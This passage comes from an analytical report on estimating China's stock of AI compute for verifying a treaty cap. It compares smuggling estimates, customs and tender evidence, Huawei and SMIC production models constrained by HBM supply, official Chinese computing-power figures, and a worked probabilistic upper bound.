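| Grunewald and Fist | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 17,000 to 780,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Compute smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Epoch AI | Compute smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates converge on a few hundred thousand, but they share methods and sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, counting each of their chips as one H100e, and then ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI reused their ranges for the resale part of its estimate. All three depend heavily on the same few newspaper investigations from 2024, and the two later estimates also draw on the Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* report. If the original count of 70 sellers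 was badly wrong, it would affect all three.

ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Supermicro case broke, although the news did not change where the chips were. This shows how sensitive such models are to a single case. ChinaTalk calculates its interval for the two years combined by adding the two yearly low figures and adding the two yearly high figures. This method is correct only if the errors in both years go in the same direction, though it is conservative for an upper bound.

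By Epoch AI's comparison, its total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47% higher in H100 equivalents (H100e). The gap is larger in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are more powerful.

An older forecast suggests how wrong these estimates can be. In October 2023 Grunewald and Fist predicted an even chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there were a concerted effort. Their later median for the same year was 140,000, about eleven times as high. In 2023 they also gave only a 20% chance that cloud companies would be a major route in 2024 alongside small traders. Yet companies that bought directly and in bulk account for most of the chips in Epoch AI's table. They left a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong, and represented it with random noise.

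### Customs records

Trade statistics offer evidence that doesn't depend on an accusation. The exporting and importing countries both record the trade, so analysts can compare their entries. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

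Smuggling would explain this pattern well. A shipper trying to avoid attention in Malaysia has a reason to declare the goods as something else, while the buyer in China has less need to lie because selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal there. At the prices in Epoch AI's case table, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 H100e if the servers held H100s, or about 180,000 if they held the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case. Malaysia alone would then account for between a fifth and just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

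But such mismatches are common in lawful trade. Importers often record the country where the goods were made, while exporters record the first place they are sent. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who sells it to a Chinese company, China may record an import from Malaysia that Malaysia recorded as an export to Singapore. Malaysia makes a lot of servers. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has been assembling racks in the state of Johor since 2023, and Supermicro's new plant there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025).

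Differences in timing and classification can also cause a gap, as can freight and insurance, which are usually included in import values but not in export values. Freight and insurance typically add a few percent, so they could not turn $0.6 billion into $3.8 billion, but sales through third countries could. Analysts could check whether Malaysia's recorded exports of servers to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to fill the gap. They could also look for similar gaps in products that nobody has a reason to smuggle.

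Imports into Malaysia are harder still to interpret. In March 2025 Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Some of those machines may have gone on to China. But buyers were also hurrying to import before new US rules due in May, and foreign companies were building real data centers in Malaysia. The customs codes don't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. That month's imports alone were worth more than half of the two-year gap between Chinese and Malaysian records, so the surge as a whole must have had other causes or involved other routes.

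The mismatch is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on smuggling through Malaysia. It would miss any shipment that the Chinese buyer also declared as something else, and any that went through Thailand or another country first. Some or all of the trade it does capture may be lawful.

Seizures are more certain but very small. In June 2026 Malaysian customs announced the seizure of 72 servers worth S$16.7 million at Kuala Lumpur airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October it announced another seizure, worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). If the 72 servers each held the usual eight chips, the June seizure came to 576 chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips into China in 2025, or about 770 a day.

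### Shipments and tenders

In September, C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that it had identified from trade data and Chinese government documents. The chips went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that is about 760 H100e, or about 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

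The same investigation found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The count is a minimum because it includes only chips that the contracts mention. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) explains that buyers often obtain restricted chips through large orders covering many products, where the chips are easy to miss. A contract for a "facial recognition server" may not list the chips inside it.

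Costello (2026) searched much more widely in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, using more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records to trace a network of 374 companies that supplied or bought restricted Nvidia chips. This is strong evidence that the Chinese military could still get such chips years after the United States restricted them, but a count of records and companies can't be converted into H100 equivalents.

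Tender records can also overstate new smuggling. One contract that C4ADS lists was for four A100s, which could have come from stock that China bought legally before the controls. Adding such chips to the ledger as smuggled imports would count them twice.

These findings also show that the detection rate depends on who is investigating. C4ADS can see perhaps a thousandth of the trade that Epoch AI estimates, while prosecutors with subpoenas and cooperative witnesses can uncover $2.5 billion in one case. An intelligence agency that intercepts traders' messages might detect a larger share still. To estimate the total, each would have to divide its findings by its own detection rate, and only the intelligence agency could estimate its own.

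### Megaspeed's missing chips

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to settle even a simple factual dispute about one company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites in late 2025 at the US government's request, it counted hardware equivalent to about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 that it had not found.

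Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had repeatedly visited Megaspeed's facilities, that the chips were where they should be, and that it had found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025). It later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but Grunewald notes that it has not disclosed how many were there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

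A gap between imports and installed chips can have ordinary causes. New servers may sit in a warehouse until a data center has the power to run them, and the import total may include chips that arrived after the inspectors left. Megaspeed could also have sold some to lawful buyers. In any of these cases the 50,000 chips would be outside China, although Chinese companies might still have rented them.

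Other evidence counts against Nvidia's account. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them denied having any of Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia was also checking one of its own biggest customers. In November 2026, Malaysia began investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported imported hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwells in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. None of this establishes that the 50,000 missing chips went to China.

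Epoch AI's estimate depends a good deal on whether Nvidia found every Megaspeed chip. On average, Epoch's model includes about half of those chips, or some 55,000 H100e. Multiplying that by 80% for accuracy and dividing by a 25% detection rate gives around 180,000 H100e, about a third of the diversion total. If Nvidia did find every chip, that part of the estimate disappears, including the undetected chips extrapolated from the Megaspeed ones.

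A newer allegation would instead raise the estimate. Two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, told *The Information* that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments, through which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more chips than in all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined. The average price per chip is the same as in the Supermicro case, so if the mix of models was similar, the chips would amount to about 420,000 H100e. Grunewald cautions that some of them may be the same chips that Megaspeed bought.

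If the report is accurate and the shipments took place by the end of 2025, the 130,000 H100e that Epoch AI had effectively accepted in April were only about a quarter of the known total. Epoch AI's guess of 25% would then be right only if no other trade remained hidden. Otherwise, the true rate would be lower. The allegation rests on two unnamed people, but it shows that the case table can double in size within months without any new smuggling.

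### Measuring the detection rate

Chips found in China could provide a better way to estimate the rate. In November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced a system with 72 Blackwell chips from Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). Chinese documents indicated that somebody had used the system as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. By Epoch AI's measure it equals about 180 H100e, too little to affect any total, but the case is evidence that a particular machine in China can be traced to the company that first bought it.

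If investigators could trace 100 smuggled chips picked at random, they could check how many had come from buyers already under suspicion. If 25 had, the detection rate would be about 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 34%. Dividing the 130,000 known H100e by that range gives a total of between 380,000 and 760,000, a far narrower range than analysts can get from tax evasion.

A random sample is difficult to get. Machines become known because their owners advertise them, borrow against them or list them in a public tender, and a secret government project would do none of these things. The sample would miss the buyers who are best at hiding chips, so the measured rate would be too high and the estimated total too low. This problem would be worse under a treaty, because the state itself might organize the purchases.

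Chips can also leave China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. If they do, counting every chip that enters China would overstate China's stock.

Washington may soon have better records of where the chips start from. On November 16, 2026, BIS introduced licensing requirements for advanced chips shipped to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. If exporters have to name each buyer, officials can check the machines in those countries against a list. Someone will still have to count the machines in person, and Megaspeed's case suggests that it should not be the seller.

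## Models of domestic chip production

Chips that Chinese firms make for domestic use do not appear in foreign sales or customs records. They already make up most of China's recorded stock, with Huawei supplying roughly 700,000 of the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese customers had at the end of 2025.

Some Chinese chipmakers publish their sales. ChinaTalk estimates the combined output of ten companies at 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. After Huawei, the largest contributors are Alibaba's T-Head (70,500 H100e) and Cambricon (44,000). ChinaTalk considers this total more reliable than its smuggling estimate because it can draw on company reports. But Huawei, which provides more than three quarters of the compute, is not publicly traded, so outsiders mostly have to estimate its output from what goes into the factories that make its chips.

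### From machines to finished chips

Chipmaking starts with a lithography machine and a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. Export controls keep the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, out of China. Its leading contract manufacturer, SMIC, therefore uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes each wafer more times. The number of machines limits how many wafers a factory, or fab, can process in a month. Each wafer is cut into separate pieces called dies, and the share of dies that work is the yield. A packaging plant mounts the logic dies, which do the calculating, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The memory dies in those stacks come from another fab, which has its own yield.

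Counting lithography machines gives only a very loose limit on chip production. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports that 270 of the 343 tools are ASML scanners able to make 7-nanometre chips, the class that Huawei's AI chips belong to. If each scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time, and a 7-nanometre wafer needs 40 exposures, the 270 scanners could process about 690,000 wafers a month. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call those figures conservative. Presumably most of the scanners do other work, and a fab needs many other machines. Still, a tenth of the scanners would have enough lithography capacity to double SMIC's advanced output.

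Yield depends heavily on die size. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, a die of area A has no defects with probability e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would yield 12%. The formula gives about 18% for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950.

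More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, about 143 against 80. Both chips use two logic dies, so one wafer supplies enough for about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Although each 950 has less computing power, the compute per wafer more than doubles without any new machines. All of this rests on the assumed 70%, and SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that put them below 50% for 7-nanometre chips.

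### A worked example

Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI both consider HBM the scarcest input. Grunewald reached the same conclusion in a forecast for 2026 and identified supply from the Chinese memory maker CXMT as the bottleneck. The example below therefore estimates how many Ascend 950DTs, the version of the 950 that needs HBM, Huawei could finish in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone.

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' estimate that CXMT's HBM production rises from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It calculates that output for 2026 is equivalent to 90,000 wafers, a quarter of the 360,000 that a full year at the higher rate would produce. The total is lower because CXMT reaches that rate only in December, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip.

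HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the yield at about 30% for making CXMT's newest memory dies and 70% for the later steps. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of about 21%. The number of dies per wafer assumes dies of about 11 by 11 millimetres, and the other inputs come from Epoch AI.

| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers finished in time | 90,000 | 90,000 wafers |
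| Huawei's share of them | 75% | 67,500 wafers |
| Wafers from XMC, a smaller maker | A tenth of CXMT's, all for Huawei | 76,500 wafers in total |
| Memory dies per wafer | 520 | 39.8 million dies |
| Memory yield | 21% | 8.4 million good dies |
| Memory dies per chip | 4 stacks of 8 | Enough for 261,000 chips |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 209,000 chips |

That is about 105,000 H100e. The simple version comes close to Epoch AI's own model, which gives a median of 240,000 chips. An analyst who overlooked the two timing corrections would have estimated more than 800,000.

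Small errors compound quickly in a chain like this. Suppose that five of the inputs (the number of wafers, Huawei's share, the dies per wafer and the two yields) could each be off by a factor of 1.25 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the total is likely to be within a factor of about 1.65 of the estimate, or between 130,000 and 350,000 chips. If they all go in the same direction, the total could be off by a factor of 3.05 (1.25⁵), which gives a range of 70,000 to 640,000.

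The wider range is safer for an upper bound because several inputs could be higher than estimated at the same time. A good year at CXMT would raise both its wafer count and its yield, and a state that wanted to conceal its output would try to make every input look smaller than it was.

The logic dies have a chain of their own. Output depends on the smaller of the two results:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ 2) and (good memory stacks ÷ 4)

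If SMIC gave Huawei 20,000 wafers a month, a third of its estimated advanced capacity in 2026, it would produce enough good dies for about 6 million chips a year, but there would be enough memory for only 261,000. The logic estimate could be twenty times too high without changing the number of chips that could be made. A single scarce input is useful to an analyst because it makes most of the other uncertainties irrelevant.

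### How Huawei got around the memory limit

The limit holds only while every chip needs that input. For 2026 Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends, six times as many as Chinese HBM could support:

| Chip | Memory | Units | Rough H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
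| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of these chips are 950PRs, which have the same logic dies as the 950DT but probably use memory similar to that in phones. This memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing users' prompts, a stage of running a model in which slow memory slows the chip less.

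The two versions have the same rating in H100e. The shortage of HBM would therefore not bound Huawei's total under a cap written in that unit, because Huawei could fit slower memory instead. The supply of logic dies or packaging would then limit production. With the same 20,000 wafers a month and enough ordinary memory, Huawei could make about 4.8 million chips, or 2.4 million H100e. That is nearly three times Epoch AI's median of 880,000 H100e for the year. All of those chips would count toward the cap, although many would be poor at generating text.

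Patel and colleagues considered slower memory in September 2025 and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. They forecast that, without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascend chips in 2026, including 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs built with CXMT's memory. Their estimate of CXMT's contribution is close to Epoch AI's, but their total now looks too low.

Even the HBM supply is uncertain. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, yet Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If Downing is right, either CXMT and XMC have supplied less than Epoch AI assumes or Huawei has a supplier that analysts have not identified. A bound based on memory supply would fail if it omitted such a supplier.

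Low yields don't necessarily stop production. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had delayed its HBM3 to the second half of 2026. By the end of August it was making small quantities of the newer HBM3E and planning to expand in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026) reported that in October CXMT decided to go ahead with production even though only a little over 20% of the output was usable. A company that had to compete on price might have waited for higher yields, but Hess's *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (2026), which puts the yield at 20% to 30%, attributes the decision to China's memory shortage.

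### Stockpiled dies and memory

Chinese firms obtained large amounts of foreign parts, so Huawei's recent output is a poor measure of what China can make. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend logic dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. They also estimate that China bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US controls announced in December 2024 took effect. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the announcement and enforcement.

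The firm TechInsights took apart the 910C and found TSMC dies and Korean memory, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). A teardown can prove that a chip has foreign parts, but it can't show how many more of those parts are stockpiled.

To estimate how much memory Huawei had left, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes. It then subtracted about 122 million gigabytes for the chips Huawei had already made, including packaging losses. The rest would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks, there would be enough for only 150,000, and if it had received all of them, 540,000. The estimate varies more than threefold with moderate changes in Huawei's assumed share because the remainder is a small difference between two large numbers.

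The memory shortage can also leave China with logic dies that have no memory. Patel and colleagues estimated that if Huawei could get HBM for all the advanced logic dies, its output in 2026 would rise from 300,000 910Cs to more than 5 million. Dies that SMIC makes and stores in the meantime could become finished chips soon after memory arrives. Estimates based on recent chip output or on the number of wafers SMIC is processing now would miss that possibility.

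Smuggled memory is a cheaper way to add compute than smuggled servers. At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes, enough HBM for 950DT chips totaling 100,000 H100e would cost about $360 million, including memory lost in packaging. The servers in the Supermicro case would cost about five times as much for the same compute. Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled HBM from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls the result highly speculative.

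### Estimates that changed

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a US under secretary of commerce, told Congress that Huawei's production capacity for the year was "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips, as Swarajya quotes him. This was in effect an official upper bound. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he was responding to lawmakers who feared that China was catching up. Three months later Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI now estimates 800,000.

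The stockpile probably explains much of the difference. Kessler was describing production capacity, and if his figure excluded chips assembled from TSMC dies, it might have been a fair estimate of what China could make on its own. But a cap on total compute has to include those chips, and the official figure was too low by a factor of four as a bound on output.

Epoch AI's own figures also rose. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman cited a report that Huawei had made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, and another that it was aiming for 400,000 Ascends in 2025. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2024 shipments at 507,000. Blablová and Rahman also mentioned, in a footnote, an estimate that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei's shell companies. That was enough for at least a million chips, but they didn't use this evidence for a higher total in their headline figures.

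By December 2025 the White House was reportedly using a much higher estimate. The House Select Committee on China cited a press report that the decision to allow H200 sales was based partly on an estimate that Huawei's capacity for the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, doubted that China could make the 910C at scale, or even at all, without foreign parts. Epoch AI now expects production of 430,000 910Cs in 2026, all with foreign memory. The high estimate supported the argument for selling more American chips, just as the low official estimate had supported the claim that export controls were working. Both governments would have similar reasons to prefer particular estimates in a treaty dispute.

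Epoch AI's September 2026 report, the most detailed public estimate of future production, projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, or 6% at the extremes of the report's confidence intervals. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that figure could stay around 1% through 2028. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that its supply could not keep up.

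Those small percentages don't make a cap very reassuring, because Nvidia's output is so large. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100e a year by 2028, so 1% would be about 1 million, almost as much as China's recorded stock at the end of 2025. If Huawei also smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it could make 11 million. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for China in 2030, which assumes much more domestic memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e.

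### Can outsiders cap the output of a fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that production is one of the easier things to control because it depends on so few companies, chiefly ASML, TSMC and the three big memory makers. Under an agreement, inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the fab to a monitored data center, and the parties could halt production at any fab they could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab for frontier chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. A secret fab could become feasible if an agreement had to cover much smaller amounts of compute, but they think it would still be easier to find than the small data centers the agreement would also have to cover.

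Their system relies on inspectors and on tracking that the parties have accepted, so it doesn't show that a government can measure the output of a fab it cannot enter. Huawei is also learning to do without the companies they list. SMIC makes Huawei's logic dies without EUV, and CXMT is starting to replace the Korean memory.

Chipmaking machinery provides a better argument that procurement intelligence can bound China's compute. A Centre for Technology & Statecraft analysis, summarized in HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026), describes China's own lithography machines as at an early stage, with a 14-year gap between prototypes and mass production. Epoch AI expects no advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030. If so, foreign sellers' records cover most of the lithography machines that China can use this decade.

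Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024. They also describe its growing network of shell companies and its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, which copies foreign machines. Japan and the Netherlands often match new US controls months later or not at all, which gives Chinese firms time to buy years' worth of equipment. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and operates fabs that might together produce more than SMIC in 2026. If so, an estimate that counted only SMIC's wafers would miss more than half of China's advanced capacity.

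SemiAnalysis identified those fabs from outside, which supports the view that large fabs are hard to hide. It is much harder to tell what a known fab is making. SMIC makes phone processors as well as Ascend dies, and it can shift wafers from one to the other without new buildings or machines. At the yields used above, shifting an extra 5% of its 2026 advanced capacity to Ascend would produce enough dies for about 370,000 H100e a year, if Huawei had the memory.

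The cautious way to set an upper bound is to assume that SMIC uses all its advanced capacity for AI chips. With 60,000 wafers a month, the same yields and no shortage of memory, it would produce about 7.3 million H100e a year, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei. A higher yield would raise the bound further.

Analysts could reduce this figure by counting the other products that SMIC's customers sell. If Huawei sold 50 million phones a year with processors the size of Epoch AI's example, those processors would use a little over a fifth of SMIC's advanced wafers. But a state that wanted more AI chips could let its phone makers buy processors from TSMC, as Oppo and Xiaomi already do.

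The dispute is partly about whether outsiders need to know how many wafers a fab processes or how many AI chips it produces. They can use tool sales and the fab's size to set an upper limit on wafers. The number of AI chips also depends on the yield and on what the fab's managers decide to make. Outsiders can only estimate these without access to the fab, and an upper limit that allows for the worst case is several times higher than the likely output.

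### As imports shrink

Chinese chips are taking a growing share of their home market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects the two companies to dominate AI servers in China. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* that analysts expect domestic suppliers to reach 90%. As the domestic share grows, errors in production models will have a larger effect on estimates of the national total. If an analyst knows imports exactly but could be wrong about domestic output by 50%, the total could be off by 10% when domestic chips make up a fifth of it and by 45% when they make up nine tenths.

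Procurement intelligence is still useful while Chinese chips contain foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, about two fifths of Huawei's compute in 2026 depends on foreign memory, so sales records from Samsung and its distributors are evidence about Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects the legal stockpile of this memory to run out in 2026. After that, foreign sellers would mostly have records of chipmaking machine sales, and those records are much weaker evidence of how many chips China makes. *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (Dexter, 2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough ASML machines for the next three years. Analysts can take those sales as early warning that capacity could grow, but can't tell from them when it will grow or what the machines will make.

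The records for packaging equipment are already patchy. Besi, a leading maker of machines that bond dies together, publishes its Chinese revenue every quarter, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. EV Group, which makes a related type of machine, is private and publishes no financial results. In March 2026 the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a bonding machine, whose sales within China will not appear in any foreign company's accounts.

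## Adding the channels into a national total

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 add up to only about 1.8 million. Most of the gap is compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, which ChinaTalk includes and Epoch AI leaves out.

| Channel | ChinaTalk, median | ChinaTalk, 90% interval | Epoch AI, median |
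|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 400,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 700,000 (Huawei only) |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 660,000 |
| Total in China | 1.82 million | | 1.76 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Not counted |

Without rented compute, the two totals are only 60,000 H100e apart, partly because ChinaTalk includes about 200,000 fewer smuggled H100e but about 200,000 more from smaller Chinese chipmakers. ChinaTalk also takes its Nvidia and Huawei counts from Epoch AI, so the agreement is weak evidence that either total is right.

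### Working backwards from demand

ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the work that China's chips do, and again got 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts compared their results only after they had finished.

The demand estimate starts with the chips needed to run trained models for chatbots, businesses, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses. That work would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. ChinaTalk assumes that deployed chips are busy 55% of the time, because demand varies and chips wait for data, so the work needs 431,000. Training adds another 128,000, which brings the minimum to about 558,000. To estimate how many chips China has ever bought, ChinaTalk divides that minimum by 20%, its estimate of the share working at a given moment, which gives about 2.8 million. A share of 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

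The last step seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work. ChinaTalk's training budget of 298 million H100e-hours a year equals 34,000 H100e running continuously. Adding the 237,000 for other work gives 271,000 in use at any moment, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published figure. Under ChinaTalk's definition of the 20%, the match between the two methods is a coincidence. ChinaTalk bases the 20% largely on conversations with other people in the field.

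### China's official figure

On April 21, 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, announced that China's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,882 exaflops at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, and the World Internet Conference (2026) says these are 16-bit operations. An H100 can perform almost 10^15 of them per second, so the official figure comes to about 1.9 million H100 equivalents.

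CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports an official total of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, the date of Epoch AI's estimates. That would be about 1.6 million H100e, a little below both outside estimates of the chips in China. But the conversion assumes that officials added up ordinary peak speeds. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip half the numbers in a calculation. If data centers reported those higher speeds, the official total would overstate the computing power of their Nvidia chips by a factor of two.

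The unit used in China's official figures for intelligent computing power has apparently changed. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, out of 280 for all computing. The Digital China Summit (2025) gives 748 exaflops for the first quarter of 2025, or 35% of all computing. China can't have increased its stock of chips eightfold in three months. A glossary from the Beijing Municipal Government defines data-center computing power in 32-bit operations and includes ordinary processors. An H100 performs about 15 times as many 16-bit operations as 32-bit ones, so misreading the unit could cause an error of more than a factor of ten.

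It is also unclear which machines officials count. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, published two 2023 totals for all computing in its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025). Counting data-center infrastructure gave 230 exaflops, while adding up the equipment shipped over six years gave 435.

*China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives 788 exaflops for the end of June 2025, so the published total doubled in the next six months. If the unit stayed the same, China added about 810,000 H100e in that time. But half of Huawei's 2025 output plus half of Epoch AI's median estimate of that year's smuggling comes to roughly 550,000. Officials may have started counting more facilities, or outsiders may have missed chips, and the published totals don't show which.

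The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) makes the official figure look far more alarming than it is by comparing it with China's total on the Top500 list of supercomputers. That list covers only machines whose owners submit results, and it ranks them by measured 64-bit performance. Most of the 6,000-fold gap therefore comes from comparing different machines and different kinds of arithmetic.

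Even a carefully defined official total would be declared by the state whose compute the verifier is trying to bound. Chinese officials currently have reasons to report rapid growth, but a cap would give them reasons to understate it. Their records could still help a verifier. CGTN (2026) reports that a national monitoring platform has connected 1.37 million of the 1.88 million petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), or about 73%. If Beijing shared the platform's records, inspectors would have specific sites and quantities to check.

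### A worked upper bound

If a cap covered all AI chips on Chinese territory and the verifier had only the public evidence for the end of 2025, it could put the known stock of legal and domestic chips at 1.2 million H100e. This is slightly above Epoch AI's recorded 1.1 million and below ChinaTalk's 1.36 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips gives a best estimate of 1.86 million.

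Epoch AI's range for smuggling is lopsided, with much more room above the median than below it. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, has this shape. Its spread, σ, can be set so that 5% of the distribution lies above Epoch AI's upper figure of 1.6 million:

σ = ln(1.6 ÷ 0.66) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.54

The fitted distribution puts the 5% point at the low end at about 270,000, close to Epoch AI's 290,000, so the fit is reasonable.

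With 1.2 million known chips, the total exceeds a cap of 2 million if smugglers brought in more than 800,000 H100e. That threshold is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.66) ÷ 0.54, or about 0.36 standard deviations above the median, so the chance of a breach is 36%. The total exceeds a cap of 3 million if smugglers brought in more than 1.8 million, and the chance of that is about 3%.

The "known" stock is also an estimate. Suppose its 90% interval runs from 960,000 to 1.5 million, a factor of 1.25 either way. The upper end is about as high as ChinaTalk's ranges for these chips allow. The range for the total then depends on whether errors in the two parts are independent or always go in the same direction.

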